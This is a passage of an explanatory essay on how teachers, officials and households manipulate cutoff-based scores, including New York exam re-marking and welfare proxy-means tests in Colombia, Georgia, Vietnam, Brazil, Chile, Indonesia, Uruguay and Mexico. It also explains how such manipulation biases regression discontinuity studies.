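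In the English results, teachers seem to have added a mark during second marking only when it turned a fail into a pass, which makes honest correction of mistakes an unlikely explanation. One extra mark on an essay usually raised the final score by four points, for example from 63 to 67. If teachers had been correcting errors wherever they found them, some papers would also have risen from 60 to 64, still a fail, and partly filled the gap there. But the gap at 64 was if anything larger than the gaps at 61 to 63.

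In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the suspicious scores, and in May the state banned schools from re-scoring papers that had narrowly failed. In June 2012 the city tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools grade the papers, at about half of its high schools, and in 2013 it extended this to all of them. The table gives the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers inflated.

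| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | about 0 | about 0 |

The 0.4 percent is not distinguishable from zero. This is stronger evidence than the Colombian data, because some schools changed their marking a year before others, and manipulation disappeared first in those schools. City officials told the researchers that they had not picked these schools for any particular reason. The estimate fell to near zero once teachers no longer marked their own school's papers, which also shows that a quirk of the exam had not produced the earlier estimates. The results can't show whether central marking would have been enough on its own, because no school had central marking without the ban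 on re-scoring. They also can't show how much uniformly generous marking there was before 2012, because such marking leaves no jump.

Dee and colleagues think that teachers inflated scores mostly to spare students the consequences of failing. They apparently weren't doing it for money or to protect their schools. In a randomised experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to Regents results, teachers inflated 41.3 percent of the scores just below a cutoff in schools with the bonus and 44.2 percent in schools without it. The practice was also more common before the state and the city began rating schools on these exams than afterwards.

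An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, probably because without the inflated score, the student would have failed, studied the material again and learned it better.

### Why manipulation spoils comparisons at a cutoff

Researchers often use cutoffs to find out whether a programme works. Households with 47 and 48 points should be almost identical except that only those with 47 get the benefit, so any difference in how their children fare should be due to the programme. This method, called regression discontinuity, fails if the households that moved from 48 to 47 differ from those that stayed at 48.

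Suppose that each of the 3,000 households expected on each side of the cutoff has one child, and that the programme has no effect on school attendance. On each side, 1,400 households have a friend in the town hall, and 90 percent of their children attend school. The other 1,600 have no such friend, and 80 percent of their children attend. If the friends move all the connected households with scores of 48 to 50 to below the cutoff, the eligible side will have 4,400 households with 86 percent attendance, and the other side will have 1,600 with 80 percent. A researcher would conclude that the programme had raised attendance by 6 percentage points.

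McCrary shows the same problem with a simulated job training scheme for people with low earnings. On average the training does nothing for the 50,000 simulated workers, but some would gain from it, and those workers cut their hours to qualify. Unusually many of the people just under the earnings limit therefore benefit from the training, which makes it look useful.

A jump in the density does not always spoil a study, because the bias depends on who moves across the cutoff. If clerks chose households at random to push under it, the two groups would remain comparable. McCrary also notes that people who can influence their scores but not control them exactly usually do not bias the results, because chance still decides which side of the cutoff they end up on. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, work out the additional assumption that a density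 test needs to detect harmful manipulation.

In Colombia the people who moved were probably not a random selection, and Camacho and Conover warn against using the 47-point cutoff in this way without allowing for the manipulation. One solution is to use data from before the manipulation began. Another is the "donut" design, which leaves out the households nearest the cutoff. In the example, it compares households at 44 or below with those at 51 or above. Because their scores are further apart, these households differ more to begin with, and the wider the gap, the more the answer depends on the researcher's assumptions about what lies inside it.

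Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe, in *Bounds on Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, keep those households and calculate a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. In the example, the researcher needs to compare the 1,600 unconnected households above the cutoff with the 1,600 below it, but cannot tell which 1,600 of the 4,400 eligible households are unconnected. Six hundred children in the eligible group are out of school. If all of them belong to unconnected households, attendance in those households is 62.5 percent, and if none do, it is 100 percent. Attendance on the other side of the cutoff is 80 percent, so the programme's effect could be anywhere from a fall of 17.5 percentage points to a rise of 20.

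## Do households game their own scores, and how?

Families usually can't see their result before they commit to their answers, unlike the officials in Colombia and the teachers in New York. But families have the most to gain, and records from Georgia, Vietnam, Brazil and Chile suggest that many act on what they know. Families in Georgia and Vietnam seem to have understated what they had, while people who shared a home in Brazil and Chile seem to have registered as separate households.

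### Georgia: asking for another interview

Georgia's Targeted Social Assistance programme pays cash each month to households with low scores. The formula introduced in 2015 combines income, spending, possessions and household make-up. Payments fall in steps as the score rises. The table gives the monthly rates from January 2019, in lari, when a US dollar was worth 2.89 lari. The totals include an extra 50 lari for each child, which families received at any score up to 100,000.

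| Score | Payment per household member | Total for a couple with two children |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30,000 | 60 | 340 |
| 30,001 to 57,000 | 50 | 300 |
| 57,001 to 60,000 | 40 | 260 |
| 60,001 to 65,000 | 30 | 220 |
| 65,001 to 100,000 | 0 | 100 |

The largest step is at 65,000. A couple with two children gets 120 lari a month more at that score than one point above it. Households in this part of the scale had a total income of about 288 lari a month, so the difference is large for them. The steps at 57,000 and 60,000 are each worth only 40 lari a month to the same family.

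A household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for another interview after a year. McConnell and Millán-Quijano analysed the records of every interview between April 2015 and June 2019, including the reason for each repeat. Scores from first interviews did not bunch around the cutoffs. Final scores bunched just below the 65,000 cutoff, but not below the cutoffs at 57,000 and 60,000. About 10 percent of households just under 65,000 had asked for another interview, compared with about 30 percent of those just over it. The agency also ordered repeat interviews, for example after a birth or the purchase of a car, and these were equally common on both sides of 65,000.

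To respond like this, a family only had to notice that it was getting nothing for its adult members and know that it could ask again. It didn't need to know the formula or even the cutoff, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented this.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano model the decision to ask much as the economist Gary Becker modelled the decision to commit a crime. A household requests an interview if

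p(1 − q)ΔU⁺ − qΔU⁻ > C

Here p is the chance that the new score brings a higher payment, and q is the chance that the agency catches the household giving false information. ΔU⁺ is the gain from the higher payment, ΔU⁻ is the loss from a penalty, and C is the trouble of making the request. The penalty is the loss of all benefits for at least a year, and it applies to any household that fails the interviewer's nine-point checklist on whether its answers are reliable. About 45 percent of requests brought a higher payment and no penalty.

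The 2019 rates show why families might gamble at 65,000 and not elsewhere. Just above that score, the family of four receives 100 lari a month in child payments, so it risks 100 lari to gain 120. Just above 57,000, it receives 260 lari a month, so it would risk 260 to gain 40.

### Which answers changed in Georgia

To find out how scores fell, the researchers took households that first scored between 65,000 and 70,000 and compared those that asked for a new interview with those the agency called back. The households that asked were much more likely to report less livestock than before. They also tended to report lower salaries and to say that they occupied less of their home. The two groups showed no such difference in land, buildings or the quality of the house. These are harder to hide than livestock, which a family can move to a neighbour's field before the interviewer arrives. Georgia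 had set out to remove easily hidden durable goods from its formula in 2013–15, but it evidently still counted animals.

Some of this may be honest. McConnell and Millán-Quijano measure attempted manipulation by whether a family requests an interview, but a family may have a good reason to request one. If its cow has died, it is poorer, and the new interview will correctly record less livestock. Families whose first score was too high by mistake also have more reason to complain if the mistake cost them 120 lari. Some bunching would therefore appear even if everybody told the truth, as it does when students retake exams they have narrowly failed. The comparison with agency-ordered interviews only partly addresses this, because those interviews followed different events in families' lives.

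The pattern of changes still makes it likely that some families hid animals, since honest corrections ought to affect houses and land too. But the researchers can't tell a family that hid its animals from one that sold them.

The families who asked because they were just over the line were not especially well off. They were 24 percent more likely than the average household in this range to own livestock and 22 percent more likely to have farmland, but 20 percent less likely to be in the top third for earnings. The formula may have scored a rural family with two cows and hardly any wages as richer than it was.

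Being just over the 65,000 line led about 25 percent of households to make a request they would not otherwise have made, and about 12 percent to make a successful one. Two versions of the bunching estimator give 11 and 13 percent as the share of households missing from just above the line. The methods give similar estimates of how many households moved across the line, but none of them separates false claims from justified ones.

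McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate the cost at 109,000 lari a month, or about $38,000, including the extra interviews. They describe this as 25 percent of the initial spending on households scoring 65,000 to 70,000. That spending was small because those households initially received only child payments, about 91 lari each, so the cost is a smaller share of what Georgia spends on the whole programme.

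The later consequences are much less certain. In their 2022 draft, McConnell and Millán-Quijano found that men in households that asked for another interview went on to work more, and that more of the young people went to university. Neither result holds in the 2024 version, which accounts for the change in benefits at the cutoff. It finds instead that women worked more. Their chance of having a formal job at some point rose by an estimated 31 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 35 points either way. The effect looks larger where the request failed (47 points) than where it succeeded (32 points), which the researchers take as a sign that benefits discourage women from working, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. Spending on children also seems to have risen, by 88 lari a month, but this estimate is only weakly significant and comes from a survey of fewer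 than 1,700 households.

They propose replacing the large step at 65,000 with many small ones. They would keep the right to another interview, because poor families could not otherwise get genuine mistakes corrected.

### Vietnam: a published income limit

Vietnamese households had a more precise target than Georgian ones, because the government published it. Between 2001 and 2015, the National Anti-Poverty Program offered poor households health insurance, school subsidies, cash and other help, worth roughly as much as the rural poverty line. To choose the recipients each year, local officials looked at families' housing and possessions, calculated income per person for those who seemed poor, and put a list of names to a hamlet meeting. A household needed the support of half the households present.

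Reported income had its own cutoff, so this was not a proxy-means test in the strict sense. The government raised that cutoff at the start of each five-year phase. In rural areas it went from 100,000 dong per person a month in 2001 to 200,000 in 2006 and 400,000 in 2011. In *Bunching and Learning in Targeting Poverty*, Nguyen looked for bunching around these cutoffs in a national household survey held every two years.

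| Survey year | Phase | Bunching households, % of population | Households reporting income below the cutoff, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| 2004 | 1 | 0.2 (not significant) | 3.1 |
| 2006 | 2 | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| 2008 | 2 | 1.0 | no comparable figure |
| 2010 | 2 | −0.1 (not significant) | 1.5 |
| 2012 | 3 | 1.0 | about 4 |
| 2014 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Early in each phase, 1 to 2 percent of the population bunched at the cutoff. If all of them had got in, they would have made up 8 to 18 percent of participants. Nguyen reports that bunching had fallen by 87, 100 and 60 percent by the end of the three phases, although the estimates for the last phase imply a fall of about 55 percent.

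The spike evidently came from people responding to the cutoff rather than from rounding, even though 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 are all round numbers. It moved whenever the government moved the cutoff, and by 2004 it had largely disappeared from 100,000, where rounding would have kept it.

It is more surprising that they did so in this survey, because officials did not use it to choose recipients. Nguyen suggests that households may have thought the survey could affect their chances of being chosen. They may also have repeated to the interviewer what they had told, or planned to tell, the local committee. This weakens a method that researchers often use, including in Colombia, of checking official scores against a survey with no benefits attached. The method works well only if people believe that their survey answers won't affect what they receive.

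Nguyen argues that people lied about their income rather than working less to reduce it. If they had cut their hours, those reporting incomes just below the cutoff should have worked less than those just above it. For main earners, the difference was about one hour a month, which was not distinguishable from zero. That rules out a large general reduction in work, but the test is not very sensitive. If the share of bunchers were five percentage points higher just below the cutoff than just above it, and each had cut 30 hours a month, average hours would differ by only 1.5, well within the margin of error. Lying still seems the more likely explanation, because people lose much less by lying than by giving up a week's work.

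### Did Vietnamese officials learn to ignore reported income?

Nguyen argues that the bunching disappeared because local officials gradually learned which evidence they could trust. A family can underreport its income, but it can't easily pass off a brick house as a bamboo one to a visiting official. Once officials understood how housing related to real income, reporting a low income no longer helped families with better housing, so they stopped doing it.

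The formal model gives each household a choice between telling the truth and reporting an income exactly at the cutoff. If θ is the logarithm of its true income and θ̄ the logarithm of the cutoff, a lie costs it (θ − θ̄)², so larger lies cost disproportionately more. Acceptance is worth T. A household above the cutoff will lie if it expects to get in and

(θ − θ̄)² < T

If T were 0.09, households with incomes up to 35 percent above the cutoff would find lying worthwhile. But their housing must also be poor enough to make the lie believable. The model assumes that housing becomes a more accurate guide to income each year, so fewer of these better-off households can pass as poor.

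Nguyen tests this by following the same households over two years. Within a phase, housing became more important to who was accepted, but reported income did not. After two years, a moderate improvement in a household's housing (half a standard deviation on an index of walls, water, toilets, rubbish disposal and lighting) reduced its chance of acceptance by a further 25 percent. The same pattern appeared among households whose housing had not changed, so rising wealth and better homes across the country don't fully explain it. The pattern did not appear between the end of one phase and the start of the next, when officials had to get used to a new cutoff. Nguyen estimates that if officials had not learned in this way, the programme would have misdirected another 1.7 percent of its budget in the first phase.

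These results are good evidence that officials changed how they selected people, but weaker evidence that this change made the bunching disappear. The cutoff stayed fixed in dong for five years while incomes rose, and that alone would reduce bunching in Nguyen's model. Suppose a household was 20 percent above the cutoff in 2002. Lying would cost it (ln 1.2)², or about 0.03, so it would lie if T were 0.09. Average reported income grew by about 16 percent between 2002 and 2004, even after adjusting for inflation. If this household's income grew as much and the cutoff did not move, it would be 39 percent above the cutoff. Lying would then cost about 0.11, which is more than T, so the household would stop even if officials had learned nothing.

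The table shows that in the third phase, bunching fell by about 55 percent while the share of households reporting incomes below the cutoff fell by about 40 percent, so much of the decline in bunching may simply reflect fewer households near the cutoff. (The 40 percent figure is rough because it comes from fewer than 2,000 households in each year.) In the first phase, bunching fell by about 85 percent and the share below the cutoff by 60 percent. That fall in bunching is harder to explain without some change in behaviour.

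Even then, households may be the ones who learned. Reported income was never decisive. Only 18 percent of the households that officials accepted had reported an income below the cutoff, and only about half of those that reported such an income got in. Households could have seen neighbours lie and be turned down, and learned that lying might not work. Or people may have realised that the survey was unrelated to the programme, and started answering it honestly while continuing to mislead the committee. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need the incomes that families reported to officials for several years in a row.

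### Brazil: when one family becomes several

A Georgian family can lower its score by hiding a cow, without changing who is counted in the family. In Brazil, people found that they could gain more by changing who was counted.

Bolsa Família, Brazil's main cash transfer, selects households by income per person. Applicants tell municipal staff their income and who lives in their household, and the staff enter the answers in a national registry, the Cadastro Único. The government can compare declared wages with employment and pension records, but casual earnings rarely leave a record, so a family slightly over the limit could qualify by understating its income, much as in Vietnam.

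At the end of 2021, Jair Bolsonaro's government replaced Bolsa Família with a programme called Auxílio Brasil and introduced a minimum payment of 400 reais per family, which it raised to 600 reais in August 2022. The minimum didn't depend on family size. Suppose a widow lives with two grown sons and none of them has any income. If they register as three families instead of one, they get 1,800 reais a month instead of 600. They can do this without lying about their income or being anywhere near the cutoff.

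Splitting a household can also get people under the income cutoff. If one of the sons earns 1,200 reais, the three have 400 reais each, above the 2022 limit of 210. If he registers separately, the other two have no income and qualify.

According to official counts, the number of one-person families receiving the benefit rose from a little over 2 million at the end of 2021 to nearly 6 million a year later. The total number of recipient families rose from about 14.5 million to 21.6 million, so people registered as living alone accounted for roughly half the growth. The number of Brazilians living alone could not have grown nearly that fast.

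Many of the new registrations may have been honest. Under the old rules, an adult without children received so little that registering was hardly worth it. A payment of 400 or 600 reais gave people who really lived alone a reason to register. The programme also expanded quickly during these months and admitted families who had been waiting. We can't tell from the national counts how many newcomers had left a larger family's record and how many had never been on one.

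Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government restored the name Bolsa Família in 2023 and began checking one-person registrations. Their number fell by more than a million during the year. In August 2023 the social development ministry also generally barred municipalities from adding one-person families once these made up 16 percent of their beneficiary families. That limit was close to the share of one-person households in Brazil's national household survey.

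The limit gives town halls a reason to check their records, but it is a crude way to decide individual cases. A man who really lives alone may have to wait because his neighbours registered falsely, while a town with few one-person families can admit someone who falsely claims to live alone. The government also kept the minimum of 600 reais per family, so a family could still get more money by splitting.

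### Chile: half the households have one member

Chilean households were already misreporting their composition under the Ficha de Protección Social, a score used from 2007 that some 200 programmes came to rely on. *A 10 años de la implementación del RSH* (Henoch, 2026) reports that people commonly left out household members or declared a disability, because these answers helped and nobody could check them. CEP, a think tank in Santiago, reported that the registry for that score contained only 75 men of working age for every 100 women. Some of the missing men were presumably fathers whom families had left off the form.

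In 2016 the government replaced the score with a social registry, the Registro Social de Hogares, which checks many answers against administrative records. Its published method divides a household's income by an index of its needs. Each additional person adds less to the index than the one before, because people who live together share costs. A household can therefore look poorer by registering as two. Suppose two sisters each earn 500,000 pesos a month and the index for two adults is 1.6. If they register together, their adjusted income is 1,000,000 / 1.6, or 625,000 pesos each. If they register separately, each has 500,000 and looks 20 percent poorer, even though both have reported all their income.

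The incentive grew during the pandemic, when the government used the registry to distribute an emergency family income. Pérez-Roa and colleagues studied the registry's records from 2016 to 2021, and distinguished newly registered households from those that had split off from existing ones. The number of registered households rose sharply as the government extended the payment to almost everyone. Many of the added households were single people, relatively young and in the labour market. Pérez-Roa and colleagues conclude that people were responding strategically to the rules. This is more plausible for the households that split than for the newly registered ones, which may include people who had lived alone for years and had never before qualified for any benefit.

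The distortion has outlasted the pandemic. On 1 December 2026, Chilean news outlets reported a study by the survey centre of the Universidad Católica, under the economist David Bravo. It was presented at an event on housing subsidies organised by the Chilean Chamber of Construction, whose members build homes. The study found that 53 percent of households in the registry had one member, compared with 22 percent in the 2024 census. The average household had 1.8 members in the registry and 2.8 in the census, according to Portalnet.cl's *Eventualmente se podría hablar incluso de fraude social*. T13's *Diferencias de 146% versus 19%* (2026) takes its headline from the growth in one-person households, which was 146 percent in the registry and 19 percent in Casen, the government's national household survey.

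Bravo spoke of manipulation and said that one might eventually even call it social fraud. Several innocent explanations are possible, though, and they account for different amounts of the gap:

- More Chileans really are living alone. Ministerio de Desarrollo Social's *Hogares Unipersonales Casen 2024* treats the growth as a genuine social change that will require smaller homes and more care for old people. But the 19 percent rise comes from the same survey, and it is far too small to explain one of 146 percent.
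- People who live alone may be more likely to register. This can't explain much either. The averages imply that the registry lists about 29 percent of its people as living alone (0.53 / 1.8), compared with about 8 percent in the census (0.22 / 2.8). Even if every person living alone had registered, the registry could reach 29 percent honestly only if it covered about a quarter of the population. In fact it covers most of it.
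- A household is not always easy to define. A lodger, or a grown-up daughter who buys her own food, may honestly count herself as a separate household at the same address. A census interviewer might put everyone together.
- Some records are probably out of date. People who registered alone in 2020 may have since moved in with a partner without reporting it. That would be convenient for them, but it is different from inventing a separate household.

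Differences in definition and old records could explain a large part of the gap, but nobody can say how much without checking addresses. The census may also overstate the share of people living alone. CEP warned that people might give the census and Casen the same answers they give the registry, to be consistent, although neither affects their benefits. If they do, the registry's error is larger than the gap suggests.

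The study's figure for disability needs more caution. The study reports that about 79 percent of people in the registry have a disability, a dependency or a special educational need, whereas a national survey found a disability in 17 percent of the population. It also says that the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap probably comes more from a difference in what the researchers counted than from lying.

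Estimates of how much money is at stake also differ. In *Estudio advierte brechas en el Registro Social de Hogares*, Retamal (2026) reports the study's estimate that more accurate targeting could pay for at least 30 percent more homes. The builders who hosted the event would welcome that. Henoch cites an estimate by Ugarte that poor targeting costs Chile between $792 million and $1,127 million a year. Most of that comes from free university places for students whose families earn too much to qualify, and the estimate covers all errors, including under-reported income.

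Chile has closed one of the routes by letting the registry count the other parent's income when a child lives with one parent, so a family now gains less by leaving the father off the form. An expert panel recommended in 2021 that the government identify households more accurately, and a revision in November 2023 added records for checking disability and dependency. But Libertad y Desarrollo (2026), the free-market think tank where Henoch works, still lists the excess of one-person households among the registry's generally accepted problems. Henoch wants large-scale checks and audits, and a single official record of each family's members that several programmes would use.

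### Why splitting is harder to detect and prevent

A density test would miss most of what happened in Brazil. If 100,000 three-person families with no income each register as three separate households, the registry gains 200,000 households, but every household has the same score as before. Comparing the registry with a census can reveal how many extra households there are, but not which of the people registered alone actually live with others.

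Softening the cutoff, as McConnell and Millán-Quijano suggest for Georgia, would not help much either. What matters for splitting is how the payment varies with household size. If b(n) is the payment to a household of n people, then n people who register separately gain

n × b(1) − b(n)

If every household gets the same payment regardless of size, three people who live together gain two extra payments by splitting into three households. They gain nothing from splitting only if the amount per person is the same for every household size. Georgia's payments work this way, so a Georgian family gains by splitting only if the split lowers somebody's score.

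Paying strictly per person is unfair to people who live alone, because they can't share rent and heating and so need more than half of what a couple needs. If a government allows for this by paying a couple 1.6 times as much as a single person, the couple can get 25 percent more by claiming to live apart. Any payment that treats people living alone fairly gives others a reason to say they live alone, so the government has to find out who lives with whom. This is harder to check than whether a home has a tap or a tile floor, because an interviewer who finds one person at home can't tell who else lives there.

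## Where did people not game the score?

Evidence that people exploit the criteria they know about is more mixed in Indonesia, Uruguay and Mexico than in the cases so far. Indonesians briefly hid one kind of possession but kept buying it. Scores in Uruguay show no bunching. In Mexico, many applicants hid things they owned, but others claimed to own things they lacked, which made them less likely to qualify.

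### Indonesia: a question about televisions

Every three or four years, interviewers in Indonesia survey poorer households, and the government uses a secret formula to turn the answers into a proxy-means score. The 2015 census covered 25 million households, about 40 percent of the population. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues describe working with the government to randomly vary two of the census questions across the country's 34 provinces. In half of the provinces, interviewers asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and in the rest they asked how many rooms the home had. In a separate random split, they asked about either mobile phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. This is the television experiment that Björkegren and colleagues cite.

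Officials held meetings across the country to explain that the census would help decide who got benefits. They did not reveal the formula, which ignored all four of the new questions. Families had good reason to think that the questions affected eligibility and would be asked again, because the 2015 census had repeated 26 of the previous census's 29 questions about possessions.

In March 2016, about six months after the census, a national survey asked some 290,000 households all four questions. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households reporting one was 1.7 percentage points lower than in other provinces. About 11 percent of households reported a television, so this was a 15 percent reduction. The other three questions had no detectable effect. By March 2017, the difference for televisions had shrunk to 0.4 points and was not distinguishable from zero.

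The seemingly small fall in 2016 implies a lot of concealment. Out of 1,000 households, 17 denied having a flat-screen television, but the census had visited only about 400. If those 400 owned flat screens as often as everyone else, 44 of them had one, so nearly two in five owners must have hidden it if all 17 denials came from visited households. The true share would be higher, since the census left out richer households. But Banerjee and colleagues think it possible that word spread to families the census never visited, in which case some of the 17 may have been among them.

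Like the Vietnamese survey, this one didn't affect who received benefits, so the experiment doesn't show how many people lied in the census itself. The researchers couldn't measure that because the census in half of the provinces didn't ask about televisions, so there were no answers to compare.

### Did Indonesians stop buying televisions?

To separate lying from real change, the researchers obtained monthly sales figures from a market research firm that covers 85 to 90 percent of the market for large flat screens. A real 15 percent fall in television ownership by March 2016 would have required sales to drop by 61 percent. Instead, sales rose slightly, though not significantly, in the provinces with the television question, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 4 percent. At least 96 percent of the fall in reported ownership was therefore misreporting. Second-hand sales would not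 explain the fall, because they would only have moved televisions to other households.

The firm released sales totals for only four groups of provinces, so an unrelated regional change could have hidden a small drop in sales, though hardly one of 61 percent. Telephone companies' records are less precise. They show no significant change in the number of SIM cards, but they can't rule out a fall of around 30 percent. The survey rules out a fall of more than 3 percent in the number that people reported.

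People hid televisions and nothing else. An interviewer who walks through a house can count the rooms and see the toilet, but a family can put a television under a tarpaulin. Phones are even easier to hide, though, so ease of hiding can't be the whole explanation. Phones were common, with more than two SIM cards per household, whereas a flat screen suggested wealth. The researchers estimated that if the formula had included the new questions, denying a television would have raised many owners' chances of qualifying by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Families could not have known these figures but may have guessed which item mattered most.

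Going without a television for several years is a lot to give up for a somewhat better chance of qualifying at the next census. Families might decide differently just before a census, which the experiment did not test, or under a simpler rule. The charity GiveDirectly used to select households with thatched roofs, and a family that knew this had a much stronger reason to put off buying a metal one.

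### Uruguay: a score that nobody could see

Uruguay has used secret scores since 2005, when it launched an emergency programme called PANES after an economic crisis. PANES paid about $70 a month, more than half of applicants' average reported income. Its score left out reported income and used other traits, such as housing and schooling. In *Government Transfers and Political Support*, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2009) treat the selection of households near the cutoff as almost random, and their estimates passed the usual checks for such comparisons. A family allowance replaced PANES in 2008. The government never disclosed how it calculated the new score, and in *The Anatomy of Behavioral Responses to Social Assistance*, Bergolo and Cruces (2020) conclude that the available evidence rules out manipulation by applicants.

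The most detailed account is of a third programme, a card for buying food, worth about $47 a month to a family with two children in 2019. After an internal report found that many recipients were not poor, the government sent interviewers to more than 250,000 households between 2012 and 2018. The score decided who got the card and who lost it. In 2013 alone, about 25,000 households lost it and 18,000 gained it.

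*Do Cash Assistance Programs Create Welfare Traps?* (Adam, 2020) explains that households never learned their scores, the traits that counted or the cutoffs. To prevent deals between local staff and families, the ministry sent most interviewers from the capital, even to distant provinces. They arrived unannounced and had to go inside the home. Supervisors joined some visits at random, and reviewers phoned families about unclear answers. The ministry calculated the score only after these checks, so interviewers could not keep adjusting a family's answers to make it qualify.

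A density test found no jump at the cutoff. The test statistic was 0.025, and a value of about 2 would have been significant. Separate tests for the capital and the rest of the country found no jump either. The sample was large enough that the test would probably have detected even a 5 percent jump. This assumes that the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bandwidth was 0.1, in which case McCrary's formula gives a standard error of about 0.02.

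The smooth density is good evidence that nobody was placing scores just inside the cutoff, but much weaker evidence that families were honest, because they did not know where the cutoff was.

Adam did find families trying to influence the outcome in other ways. Losing the card made a household 31 percentage points more likely to ask for another visit. Households that had the card also seem to have avoided interviewers. Before each successful visit to a known address, interviewers had made an average of 0.58 failed attempts at homes with the card and 0.42 at homes without it, though some of those attempts may have failed because nobody was home. About 8 percent of households near the cutoff said they did not receive the family allowance although official records showed they did.

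Uruguayans responded much more clearly to a rule they could understand. The family allowance had an income limit as well as a score, and every two months officials checked recipients' incomes against records that included their registered wages. Bergolo and Cruces estimate that the allowance reduced registered employment by 6 percentage points, or 13 percent, and by 19 percent among single mothers. About half of the people who left registered jobs seem to have stopped working. The other half seem to have moved to unregistered jobs, and only that move counts as gaming.

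Adam found that the food card, which had no income limit of its own, reduced registered work only among people whose families also received the allowance and so had to stay under the allowance's income limit. This suggests that the limit was the main cause of the reduction, rather than people needing the wages less.

### Mexico: applicants who made themselves look richer

When Mexico extended its cash programme Oportunidades to cities in 2002, it opened registration desks for two months and advertised them. Applicants described their homes and possessions, and staff calculated a poverty score. Applicants who seemed eligible then received a home visit to check their answers. The benefit was worth about 26 percent of a recipient family's spending (Martinelli, 2009, *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres*).

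*Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compared what people said at the desk with what interviewers saw in their homes. Blattman's *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I’d thought of* reproduces the paper's figures for individual items. The percentages on the left are out of people who had the item, and those on the right are out of people who did not.

| Had it but denied it | % | Lacked it but claimed it | % |
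|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83 | Toilet | 39 |
| Truck | 82 | Tap water | 32 |
| Video recorder | 80 | Gas stove | 29 |
| Satellite television | 74 | Concrete floor | 25 |
| Gas boiler | 73 | Refrigerator | 12 |
| Phone | 73 | | |
| Washing machine | 53 | | |

The figures on the left probably overstate how many applicants lied, because only people who passed at the desk got a home visit. Suppose 100 car owners apply and half deny having one. If 40 of the liars pass but only 10 of the honest owners do, 80 percent of the owners interviewers visit will have lied. The figures on the right are probably too low, because people who falsely claimed a toilet were more likely to fail at the desk and never get a visit.

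Martinelli and Parker attribute the false claims to embarrassment. Most people in poor urban neighbourhoods had a toilet and running water, and it was humiliating to tell an official that you didn't. Where benefits were larger, people hid more of what they had and made fewer false claims, as you would expect if they weighed money against pride. However, the size of the benefit depended on the children's sex and school grade, so families entitled to more may have differed in other ways. The Wilson Center's *Mexico's Oportunidades*, a summary of a talk by the two researchers, adds that women were more likely than men to claim things they lacked, and that such claims were more common among people with more education.

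Some of the wrong answers were probably mistakes. A family that shares a neighbour's tap might reasonably say it has running water. Even a husband and wife can disagree about what they own. Silverio Murillo reported on a World Bank blog that 10.1 percent of households would count as poor if the wife answered the questions but not if the husband did, and the reverse was true of another 8.1 percent. But mistakes alone would not explain why false claims became rarer as the benefit grew.

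Other research suggests that shame affects answers when there is no benefit to gain. *Stigma in Welfare Programs* (Celhay, Meyer and Mittag, 2026) found that welfare recipients were less likely to fail to report it in surveys where more of their local network was also on welfare, and it presents evidence against explanations other than stigma. Some of the Uruguayans who denied receiving the family allowance may have been embarrassed too.

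In Mexico, home visits could catch applicants who hid possessions, but not most of those who hurt their chances by claiming things they didn't own, because people rejected at the desk were not visited. Martinelli warns that the programme may have rejected eligible families this way. It is hard to design a score that avoids this problem, because the items whose absence best identifies the poor are also the ones people are ashamed to lack.

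### What separates these cases from heavy gaming?

The size of the benefit explains differences within a programme better than differences between programmes. In Georgia, scores bunched at the cutoff where payments dropped most, but not at the cutoffs with smaller drops. But New York's teachers changed thousands of marks for no apparent personal gain. PANES offered poor families payments worth half their reported income, yet its cutoff seems to have remained usable for research.

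Knowing the formula matters most for gaming a score precisely. Colombian scores began to pile up at 47 after officials received the formula, and nothing similar happened in Uruguay, where the formula stayed secret. But people can still try to game a score without knowing the formula, as Indonesians did by hiding their televisions.

Misreporting is much more common than real change, probably because it is easier. Denying that you own a television, for example, is much easier than doing without one. Uruguayans did give up registered jobs, but officials were checking wage records, so families couldn't simply lie about registered pay.

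Checks don't always deter people. Many Mexican applicants hid their cars even though a home visit could reveal them, perhaps because they didn't expect a visit or thought they had nothing to lose. In Vietnam, by contrast, bunching declined as officials relied more on housing they could see. Uruguay's unannounced visits gave families little time to hide anything, though people could still refuse to open the door.

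The largest and most precise manipulation occurred where an official could see the score, change it and gain from the change. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover traced much of the motive to local politics. Uruguay kept these conditions apart by sending interviewers from the capital and calculating the scores afterwards. It also gave regional officials a legal way to help people in urgent need, through a quota of temporary cards equal to 0.5 percent of the total. The quota may have reduced the temptation to falsify scores, but nobody has tested that.

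Georgia shows that families can produce bunching without an official's help if they can keep asking for new interviews. Many Uruguayans also asked for new visits, and it isn't clear why their scores didn't bunch. Attitudes may have contributed, since in the World Values Survey Uruguayans condemned false benefit claims more strongly than people in any other Latin American country. But the two countries also differed in their interviewing methods and payments. With so few cases and so many differences between them, we can't tell how much each condition contributes.

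### How common is gaming?

Nobody knows what share of programmes suffer serious gaming, and counting the published cases would not give a reliable answer. Researchers can build a whole article around a sudden jump in the distribution of a country's poverty scores, but a smooth distribution is much less interesting. Adam reports Uruguay's smooth distribution in a few lines, as a routine check in a study of whether benefits discourage people from supporting themselves. A researcher who tested a score, found no sign of gaming and had no other question to answer would probably not publish.

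Published evaluations probably also have the opposite bias, making scores look less gamed than they are, because economists who find bunching at a cutoff they had hoped to use may abandon the study or choose a different programme. Many of the published checks are also too imprecise to rule out a large jump at the cutoff, as Fitzgerald found.

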